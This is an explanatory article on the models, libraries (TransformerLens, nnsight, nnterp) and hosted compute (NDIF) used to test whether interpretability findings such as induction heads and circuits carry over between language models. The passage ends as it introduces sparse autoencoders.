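# Open Model Suites and Shared Tools for Checking Interpretability Findings Across Language Models

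## What it takes to check a finding on another model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability inspect and alter the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks produce their outputs. They have produced detailed accounts of how a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does things such as continue a repeated phrase or work out which of two people a sentence is about to name. Many of these accounts are based on experiments with a single model, often a small and old one. Since 2022, several groups have released sets of models, software libraries and free computing that make it easier to repeat an experiment on another model. How much these resources help depends on what an interpretability finding consists of and what it would mean for a second model to share it.

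### How a finding comes about

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of this process that much later work follows. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second block, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Its parameters, or weights,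 are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text.

For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the tokens before it. To say that a head "attends" to a token means only that this weight is large. Some heads put most of it on the token immediately before, and finding them takes little more than averaging. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott uses this score for a head *h* on a sentence of *n* tokens, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025):

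$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here *A<sub>h</sub>(i, i−1)* is the weight that the head gives, at token *i*, to the previous token. A score near 1 marks a previous-token head. The score does not show what the rest of the model does with the information.

Elhage and colleagues found one use for it in a model with two layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer attended mainly to the previous token, and several heads in the second layer, which they named induction heads, depended on it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word a single token, the first-layer head writes into the residual stream at "Lovelace" that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to "Lovelace" because the token before it matches the current one, and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. This works for any pair of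 tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

Researchers test an account like this by changing an activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. An ablation removes a component's contribution, and patching swaps in an activation from a run on a different text. If the account is right, ablating the previous-token head should leave the induction head with nothing to match, and the model should get worse at continuing repeated sequences.

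The method used to remove a head matters. Setting its output to zero is simplest, but later components may rely on its usual output, so zeroing can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing and used the head's average output on similar sentences instead. A control matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on three models that were predicting synthetic sequences. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while the 3-billion model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect on performance, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

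A circuit is a set of components, and the links between them, that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues mapped one in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task was to complete sentences like "When Ada and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes previous-token heads and induction heads, but here the induction heads help to signal that a name is a repeat. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy the name, backup heads copied it instead, so the structure they saw depended partly on what they had removed.

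*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In the GPT-2 case, all three steps used one set of weights.

### What counts as another model

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters, and its training data. Changing any of these produces a different instance, so retraining a model on the same data with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) produces a different instance even if no user could tell the two apart.

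A claim about "language models" therefore generalises from a sample to a population, and a single model is a poor basis for it. All three ingredients affect what forms inside a model, but it isn't settled which findings they affect or by how much. The available models are also not a representative sample of the possible ones, since developers train and release them for their own commercial or research reasons. Trott compares this problem to one in cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

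Some findings cannot, even in principle, carry over to another model as stated. In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of noun phrases. The head numbers mean nothing outside that model, because the outputs of a layer's heads are added together, and renumbering the heads would not change what the model computes. The layer number is not arbitrary in this way, because layers run in order. To know what to expect in another model, a reader first has to restate the finding, and there are several ways to do that.

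The universality hypothesis is the optimistic view that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues (2020) put it forward as a speculative claim in *Zoom In*. If its strong form is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and circuits and look for its entries in each new network. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to investigate every model separately. A cross-model check repeats a published experiment on a model that the original study did not use, and is a direct way to find out where a given finding lies between these extremes. Reproduction repeats the experiment on the original model, so it can expose an error in the first study but does not test universality.

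### Five ways to share a mechanism

Trott proposes five ways two models might have "the same" mechanism. He borrows the approach from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers compare cells by properties such as function, connections and gene expression.

| What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | All the models tested contain heads that do X. |
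| Position | Heads that do X sit about halfway up the stack of layers. |
| Time of development | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relation to other components | Heads that do X sit in the layer right after heads that do Y. |
| Place in weight space | The parameters of heads that do X fall in the same region in every model. |

In his view, only the first is strictly necessary. The others add information, and one can hold without another. When he measured previous-token heads in Pythia models trained with different random seeds, the heads appeared at closely matching times, but their locations were much less consistent.

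Induction heads have the longest record on these five counts, and Trott rates them a promising candidate for generalisation because they do well on the first four. The evidence on function is strong. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They defined an induction head purely by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must make that token more likely as the next output. Every ordinary model with more than one layer formed such heads.

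The relation between heads is less certain to carry over to another model. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues took apart, the induction head relied on a previous-token head, as in the Ada Lovelace example. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a different route, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. This route only works if the residual stream contains information about positions, which it does not in models with rotary attention, a common way of handling word order. The same group also built a one-layer model in which each head could blend a token's matching information with that of the token before. This model could learn from context in a way that ordinary one-layer models cannot, without relying on an earlier head. A check of behaviour alone would count all of these cases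 as agreement, even where no previous-token head feeds an induction head.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found induction heads mostly in the early-middle layers of 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) produced exceptions by changing how a model gets its depth. They trained three models of the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was conventional, one grew from four layers to 36 by copying blocks of its own layers, and one ran a block of layers twice in each pass. All three have induction heads, but in the grown model strong ones recur at multiples of four layers and reach well into the later part of the stack. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend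 from two heads that existed before the first copying step. The model with the repeated block shows a similar recurrence, but the conventional model does not.

The timing of induction heads looks steadier. Yin and Steinhardt saw them emerge in every Pythia model they tracked at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues placed the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models with a different design and different training data. However, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal task in a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. If something similar holds in full-size models, induction heads may emerge at different times in models trained on texts of very different lengths.

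Trott knew of work on induction heads for every criterion except their position in weight space. The same analysis by Muşat and colleagues partly fills this gap. They proved that training in their setting stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and observed that just three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. These results do not show whether induction heads in different models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, occupy corresponding regions.

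A finding about a head's function can combine two claims, one about what the head does and another about how much the model depends on it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without further training. They noted that their causal evidence came from small models, and they did no ablations on the large ones. Yin and Steinhardt later ablated induction heads but spared function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. In models above 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples about as much as removing random heads did. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head mattered about equally.

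The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. The earlier study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models. The results also depend on a model's size and how it was built. In the experiments of Kapl and colleagues, the grown and repeated-block models lose more performance than the conventional one when induction heads are removed. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality. That seems right about how important these heads are, but the results don't contradict the claim that nearly all models have them.

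### The case for studying one model

Some people who study a model's internals don't want to generalise to other models. Psychologists distinguish idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, and one can hold that interpretability is idiographic. Wang and colleagues name GPT-2 small in their subtitle, and no finding about another model could make their description of GPT-2 small false. Someone responsible for a particular deployed system has an even better reason to care only about that system.

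Trott grants that generalisation is not a concern if the aim is to describe one model. But he replies that the field mostly aims for findings that generalise, since its founding texts refer to universal circuits, and that its work would be far more tractable if such circuits existed. Otherwise researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and, as *Zoom In* put it, hope they stop changing every year. His first claim is a fair description of how people write, but the second is a reason to want universality, not evidence for it. The exchange does establish that a paper on one model needs to test a second only if its conclusions are not limited to the first.

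A related objection is that automated methods may soon find circuits in any model, so researchers would not need to extrapolate from one model to another. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the many separate circuits resemble each other, and automation would also have to be cheap.

### What a check costs

A researcher who wants to know whether the GPT-2 circuit for names exists in Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, first needs the model's weights. Meta publishes them, but the companies with the strongest models keep theirs private, and a researcher can't ablate a head through a service that returns only text. Testing claims about timing also requires checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through training, and testing claims about chance variation requires models trained from several random seeds. Trott concedes that most developers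 release neither, though he notes that a study of position or relation doesn't need checkpoints.

After getting the weights, the researcher needs access to the model's internals. Ordinary software for running a model returns its predictions, but this experiment requires pausing the model partway through, reading one head's output and overwriting it. Someone also has to rewrite the original code, because it assumes GPT-2's layout and names for its parts.

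The test sentences also need to be adapted to the new model. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, filled with names, places and objects that are each a single token in GPT-2. The words had to be single tokens because the roles in the circuit belong to particular positions, such as the second mention of the repeated name or the token after its first mention. A different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split a name in two and shift everything after it. The averages that replace the outputs of ablated heads would then mix positions with different roles. The standard test for induction heads avoids this problem because it uses a string of random tokens followed by its own repeat, which works in any vocabulary. That may be one reason why induction heads have such a long record of study across models.

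If the original finding used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list called a dictionary, the researcher must also train a new dictionary for the new model. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Trott ran his study of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on a 2022 Mac laptop, but the largest Llama 3 model has about a thousand times as many parameters, and running it requires renting a cluster of graphics processors. Checking a finding also takes the researcher's own time. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, one group of heads after another, and designed separate experiments to find out what each group did. The researcher has to make many of the same judgements again in a new model, where the functions may be split differently among the heads.

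Model suites such as Pythia supply weights, checkpoints and seeds, and benchmarks supply test data. The software libraries TransformerLens and nnsight give access to a model's internals and greatly reduce how much code researchers must rewrite. Gemma Scope, a release from Google DeepMind, provides trained dictionaries, and the hosting service NDIF provides the hardware. AI agents that repeat experiments may save researchers some time.

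## Software libraries and remotely hosted models

Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers run most of them with transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, whose website hosts the weights. The library runs on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks that lets researchers attach a hook to any part of a model. A hook is a small function that runs whenever that part finishes computing, and it can copy or replace the part's output.

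Hooks are enough for an experiment on one model but become awkward with a second, because the transformers library has separate code for each model architecture and the parts have different names. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). The library TransformerLens gives the parts of every supported model the same names. Another library, nnsight, keeps each model's own names but can send the experiment to a server where the model is already running.

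### One program for every model

Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published TransformerLens in 2022. Versions 1 and 2 contained a single transformer program, HookedTransformer, written for interpretability work. To load GPT-2, the library downloaded the weights, renamed and rearranged them to fit HookedTransformer, and ran it instead of Hugging Face's code. HookedTransformer had hook points throughout the model, which are named places where software can read or replace activations. The hook point for the residual stream entering the first layer was named `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` for both GPT-2 and Llama, so a researcher could often move an experiment to another model by changing the model's name in the code.

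The shared program made models laborious to add, because it had to reproduce every variation in how architectures represent word order, normalise vectors and arrange attention heads. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), Jonah Larson, who became the project's main maintainer in February 2026, calls this the biggest difficulty with versions 1 and 2. Larson writes that support lagged behind the field while requests for particular models piled up. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families when it came out.

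If the rebuilt version of a model computed something slightly different from the original, a researcher comparing two models could also mistake a software error for a real difference between them. The lag probably affected which models people compared, because older models and models close to existing designs were the easiest to support. Agreement among those models is weaker evidence of universality than agreement among models with unusual designs.

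### TransformerLens 3.0

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reverses the arrangement with a new component called TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own code with the weights as published. An adapter, written once for each architecture, maps the parts of that code onto a short list of general components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks (the layers). The bridge then places hook points on these components under uniform names ending in `hook_in` and `hook_out`. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`, although the old name still works.

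Contributors to TransformerLens now add a model by writing an adapter instead of rebuilding the model. Larson reports that the library supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, and according to the TransformerLens migration guide it now supports more than 50 architectures. There are far more models than architectures because one adapter works for every model with the same architecture, including versions that other people have trained further. The number of architectures is more informative for testing universality, since thousands of variants of a few models don't provide thousands of independent tests.

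A test suite compares each adapter's output with that of the original Hugging Face model. The results appear in TransformerLens' public table, *TransformerBridge Models*, which lists each model's status, the quality of its generated text and the date of verification. The maintainers are still working through the list, so some listed models are not yet verified, and they test text quality only in English. Verification shows only that the bridge runs a model correctly, not that components with the same name do the same job in different models.

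Some architectures are also supported less fully than others. Larson describes the support for Mamba as a rough proof of concept. Mamba processes text without attention heads, so a claim about induction heads would have no direct counterpart there anyway. The first release also dropped the old options for splitting a model across several graphics processors, which large models need, and the maintainers were still working out a replacement. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft new adapters, and hopes to automate the work eventually.

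The new design also requires maintainers to update an adapter when Hugging Face reorganises a model. HookedTransformer was the library's own code, so it stayed the same through such changes.

### What the library does to the weights

By default, versions 1 and 2 also rewrote a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyse. Version 3.0 does this only if the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The rewriting preserves the model's predictions when done correctly, but it changes some of the internal numbers that researchers compare.

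Most of it concerns normalisation. Before a layer reads a token's vector from the residual stream, it rescales the vector. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm. For a vector *x* with *d* entries and mean *x̄*, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the typical size of what remains, and applies a learned scale *w* and a learned bias *b*:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}},\qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)=\hat{x}\odot w+b$$

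The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The next operation multiplies the result by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias *c*. The project's own derivation, *further comments*, shows that the learned scale and bias can move into this operation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W+c=\hat{x}\,W'+c',\qquad W'=\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W,\quad c'=bW+c$$

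This step, called folding, is exact. It replaces two sets of numbers that only ever act together with a single matrix to study.

Centring uses the fact that LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Since every layer discards the mean of the vector it reads, nothing is lost if no layer writes one. The library therefore takes each matrix that writes to the residual stream and subtracts from every row that row's average:

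$$W_{ij}\;\rightarrow\;W_{ij}-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}W_{ik}$$

It does the same to the biases that write to the stream. For the weights that read from the stream, subtracting the average of each column of *W′* makes no difference either, because the entries of *x̂* always sum to zero.

Two further steps don't depend on the kind of normalisation. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. The function that converts logits *z* into probabilities ignores any constant *a* subtracted from all of them:

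$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_i-a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-a}}$$

The library shifts the logits so that they average zero. This changes individual logits but not the probabilities or the difference between any two logits.

The remaining step concerns attention. A head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier tokens, called values, and in some models each value includes a fixed bias *b<sub>V</sub>*. The attention weights sum to one, so this bias comes through the average unchanged and adds the same amount to the head's output for every text. The library moves it out of the heads and into the bias of the whole attention layer:

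$$b_O'=b_O+\sum_h b_V^{\,h}\,W_O^{\,h}$$

Here *W<sub>O</sub><sup>h</sup>* is the matrix through which head *h* writes to the residual stream, and *b<sub>O</sub>* is the layer's original bias.

Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's typical size without subtracting the mean and has no learned bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot w$$

With RMSNorm, folding the scale still works, but centring changes the next layer's input. Take the vector (3, 1) and ignore the learned scale. LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1) whether or not an earlier layer has removed the mean. RMSNorm turns it into about (1.34, 0.45), or into (1, −1) if the mean has been removed. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore tells users to switch off centring and bias folding when they fold RMSNorm.

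| Step | With LayerNorm (GPT-2) | With RMSNorm (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the learned scale into the next layer | Output unchanged | Output unchanged |
| Fold the learned bias | Output unchanged | No bias to fold |
| Centre weights that write to or read from the residual stream | Output unchanged | Output would change |
| Centre the unembedding | Logits shift, probabilities unchanged | Logits shift, probabilities unchanged |
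| Move value biases into the layer's bias | Output unchanged | Output unchanged |

Suppose a researcher compares the lengths of residual stream vectors in GPT-2 and Llama, taking the GPT-2 figure from a study that used version 2 and measuring Llama with version 3. The GPT-2 vectors have had their mean removed and the Llama vectors have not, so some of the difference could come from the software. Compatibility mode doesn't solve the problem, because centring is valid in GPT-2 but not in Llama. Using raw weights for both models makes the comparison cleaner, but the researcher has to measure GPT-2 again.

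The default also affects ablations. In version 2, setting a head's output to zero removes only the part that varies with the text, because the library has already moved the constant part elsewhere. In version 3, the same line of code also removes the constant if the model has value biases. GPT-2 has them and Llama 3 does not, so the change affects only the GPT-2 side of the comparison. Replacing the head's output with its average, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of GPT-2, avoids the difference because the average includes the constant wherever it appears. Probabilities and differences between logits are safe for similar reasons. Studies that report how much each component adds to a single logit need more care, and the migration guide recommends compatibility mode for existing code of that kind.

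The rewritten weights leave the model's output unchanged only in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the rewritten weights round differently. The difference is usually unimportant, but it can matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative MLPs (the experts) in a layer and sends each token through only a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the layer's output a lot. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, a model of this type, at half precision (16 bits per number). The logits differed from the original model's by an absolute error with a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is small for most purposes, but the errors could be larger on the few tokens that went to a different expert. The documentation recommends either skipping the weight processing, as the library now does by default,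 or using higher precision.

### Recording an experiment with nnsight

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), a group centred on Northeastern University in Boston, instead separate interpretability code from the code that runs the model. The two are usually mixed together. This hardly matters on a laptop, but when a model is spread over many processors, every researcher who wants to change one activation has to become an expert in running large models. Separating the code lets a researcher write only the experiment, which another system can then run.

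One example sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". A neuron here is a single entry in the intermediate vector of an MLP. The change inverts the meaning of the model's output, from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight.

In the design that the paper describes, those three lines don't run when Python reaches them. The library records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which operation. The model's own computation is also a graph, with a set of values *V* and a set of operations *A*. The experiment adds new values *V′* and new operations *A′*, and two kinds of arrow connect it to the model:

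$$\text{getters: } G\subseteq V\times A',\qquad \text{setters: } S\subseteq V'\times A$$

A getter takes a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter puts a value from the experiment back into the model. In the example, a getter fetches the MLP's intermediate vector, an added operation overwrites three entries, and a setter returns the edited vector to the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can use the output of layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 5 has already finished by the time layer 20 runs.

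When the block of code ends, the library merges the two graphs and runs the model. It discards intermediate results once no remaining step uses them, except those the researcher has marked with `.save()`. The merged graph contains no weights and can be stored as a text file. The researcher can therefore run it on a local copy of the model or, by adding `remote=True`, send it to a server.

The current software keeps this way of writing experiments but runs them differently. According to the spring 2026 developers' guide to nnsight, the library now extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. Researchers can therefore write ordinary conditions, such as altering layer 10 only if a value in layer 5 exceeds some threshold. They must also request layers in the order the model runs them.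 Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 makes the program fail or hang, because layer 2 has already run.

nnsight wraps the existing model, so it needs no adapter and works with any PyTorch network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared its speed with other libraries on a single machine. Loading Llama 3.1 8B took 6.0 seconds with nnsight and 20.6 seconds with TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens was converting the weights. Patching activations took about a third of a second with either. They concluded that researchers should choose between the libraries by features and convenience. The comparison predates TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts weights by default.

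### A common set of names

An experiment in nnsight still has to use Hugging Face's names for a model's parts and handle the format in which each part returns its result. That format can change without warning. In version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of as the first item in a tuple, a list-like container. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

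Older code wrote `output[0]` to take a layer's activations out of the tuple that the layer returned. When the layer returns a plain array instead, the same expression selects the first text in the batch. An intervention meant for 32 sentences then changes only one, and the program raises no error. The average effect would look much smaller in Llama than in an unaffected model, and a researcher could report that the finding does not hold in Llama. GPT-2's layer output has since changed in the same way. The spring 2026 guide describes it as a tuple, while the documentation for nnsight version 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes it as a plain array.

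Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around nnsight, to solve both problems. It gives the parts of each model the same names, so `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the activations after the sixth layer (the count starts at zero) in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whatever form the underlying code returns them in. It still runs the Hugging Face implementation of each model. Whenever a researcher loads a model, nnterp checks that outputs have the expected shape, that any requested attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers has consistent effects. These checks caught the 4.54 change on the day it appeared.

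The paper reports 16 supported architecture families in its abstract and 21 in a later section, with more than 50 model variants. Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle errors. When the paper came out in November 2025, the library's hook points didn't give standard access to the neurons inside an MLP or to the vectors from which heads compute their attention weights, so a study like that of Wang and colleagues would still have required model-specific code for some steps.

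Dumas presented nnterp as a middle way between the consistent names of TransformerLens and the exact model behaviour of nnsight. TransformerLens 3.0 has since taken much the same approach, adding uniform names on top of the original model. For large models, the most important remaining difference is that nnsight can run experiments on remote machines.

### Following a request through NDIF

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the combined memory of ten of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that well-equipped laboratories use. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps models of this size loaded and lets many researchers share them. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, a team at Northeastern University develops it, and it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

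Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream halfway through the 405-billion-parameter model for one sentence. In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight first builds the intervention graph on the researcher's computer, using only an outline of the model that contains the shapes of its arrays but not its weights. nnsight can also use the outline to check the shapes in the experiment before sending anything. It then converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF's web server, which puts it in a queue for the requested model.

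The model's weights are split across many processors. One of them receives the graph and copies it to the others, and they run the model together. When the experiment needs an activation whose pieces are on different processors, the system assembles it, applies the researcher's operations to the whole, and splits it up again. The system stores the saved results and notifies the researcher's computer that the run is complete, and nnsight downloads the results. The saved variable then looks to the researcher as if the model had run locally.

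Sharing one copy of a model is safe only if users can't damage it. NDIF accepts only operations from an approved list and gives users no direct access to the weights, although they can simulate a changed weight by changing the activations it affects. Anthropic's internal system Garçon, an earlier tool for the same purpose, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

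The usual alternative at a university is a computing cluster, where a researcher reserves whole machines and loads the model on them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both methods with a standard patching experiment on 32 sentences from the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. They used OPT, a family of models from Meta, and Llama 3.1. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Loading, cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
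|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each request takes longer because data has to travel over a network. A researcher on a cluster loads the model once and can then run many batches. On these figures, the cluster catches up after about nine batches with the 8-billion-parameter model and about 114 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and a full study can easily need more. NDIF therefore helps more with access than with speed, since the cluster figures apply only to researchers who already have the machines and know how to run the model on them.

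The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was significantly faster at patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then receive them back, while NDIF makes the change on the server and returns only the final measurement. Both systems ran on private servers with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, so the gap could differ on another network.

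In a simulation of the service with 1 to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single processor, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. At the time, the system handled requests to the same model one after another, and its developers planned to combine them into shared runs.

NDIF is free to use with a registered key. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. The newest of these, gpt-oss, was released in August 2025. NDIF also loads other open models on request, including training checkpoints, so researchers could study when a mechanism develops in a model too large for their own machines.

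NDIF tracks each user's consumption to share the hardware fairly. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing is for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can install the software on their own hardware, but researchers outside the US who lack a large cluster would gain most from the hosted models. The service also relies on a public grant and one supercomputing centre, and it can't help with closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing their weights, and encourage them to do so.

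### The same measurement in two models

An example shows how much of a cross-model check these tools cover. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" already favours "Paris" halfway through its layers. The usual method is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at the last token, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. This gives a probability for every token at that depth.

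GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so the halfway points come after 6 and 16 layers. The libraries refer to them as follows:

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in each residual vector | 768 | 4,096 |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[15].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[15]` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.6.hook_in` | `blocks.16.hook_in` |

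The numbers differ by one because the libraries count layers from zero, and the input to layer 6 is the output of layer 5. Someone who reads "layer 6 of 12" as `h[6].output` gets the state after seven layers. This mistake shifts the measurement by 8% of the model's depth in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama.

The software loads the model, splits the text into tokens, runs the model and returns the vector at the chosen place. Calling the model's own final normalisation applies LayerNorm in GPT-2 and RMSNorm in Llama, so the researcher doesn't have to write either. nnterp has a built-in logit lens, so the same function works for both models with only the model's name and the layer number changed. A researcher whose computer doesn't have enough memory for Llama can run the nnsight version on NDIF. Processing the weights in TransformerLens doesn't change the probabilities, though it would change the length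 of the residual vector in GPT-2.

Researchers choose which layers to compare. Layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 16 of Llama are both halfway through their models, but Llama has applied ten more layers of computation by that point. If "Paris" is likely at layer 16 of Llama and unlikely at layer 6 of GPT-2, GPT-2 might lack the mechanism, or the mechanism might just sit two layers later. Measuring at every layer and comparing the two curves is safer, and it adds little computation because a single run already passes through all the layers.

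Researchers also have to account for differences in tokenization. "Paris" with a space before it is one token in both models, but other cities may be split differently. The answer-tracking tool in nnterp uses the first token of each answer, with and without a leading space. This works for comparing London and Lyon, but it would fail for two names that begin with the same token, and which names do so depends on the tokenizer. Llama's tokenizer also puts a special marker at the start of a text by default, while GPT-2's does not, which shifts every position by one. Reading the last token avoids this problem here, but an intervention on a particular word has to account for the shift. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patch Llama's activations for "Colosseum" into a sentence about the Louvre to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". Their code hard-codes the positions of the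 two words as 5 and 6, which researchers would need to check again for GPT-2.

It is also unclear which score to compare. GPT-2 spreads its probability over about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 over about 128,000, and the larger model is more confident about most facts. A 10% probability halfway through means something different if the model ends at 30% than if it ends at 95%. Researchers could compare ranks, or express each model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" as a share of its final preference, but the two scores might disagree. The logit lens can also miss the answer, because the vector at half depth may contain it in a form that the final steps can't decode. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, and this problem may be worse in one model than in the other.

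Some experiments can't move to the other model in this way. The three neurons that turn "truth" into "lie" are numbers 394, 5,490 and 8,929 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP in GPT-2 small has only 3,072 neurons, so two of those numbers don't exist there and the third refers to an unrelated neuron. To check the finding, the researcher would have to search GPT-2 small for neurons with a similar effect and decide how similar the effect has to be.

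## Released sparse autoencoders

Looking for a neuron in a second model is difficult even apart from the numbering, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. This is probably because a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping directions in its activations. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to list these directions in a dictionary, whose entries they call latents. They train the SAE on activations from one place in an already trained model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Many latents are active on recognisable kinds of text, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency, so researchers can state findings in terms of latents instead of neurons.

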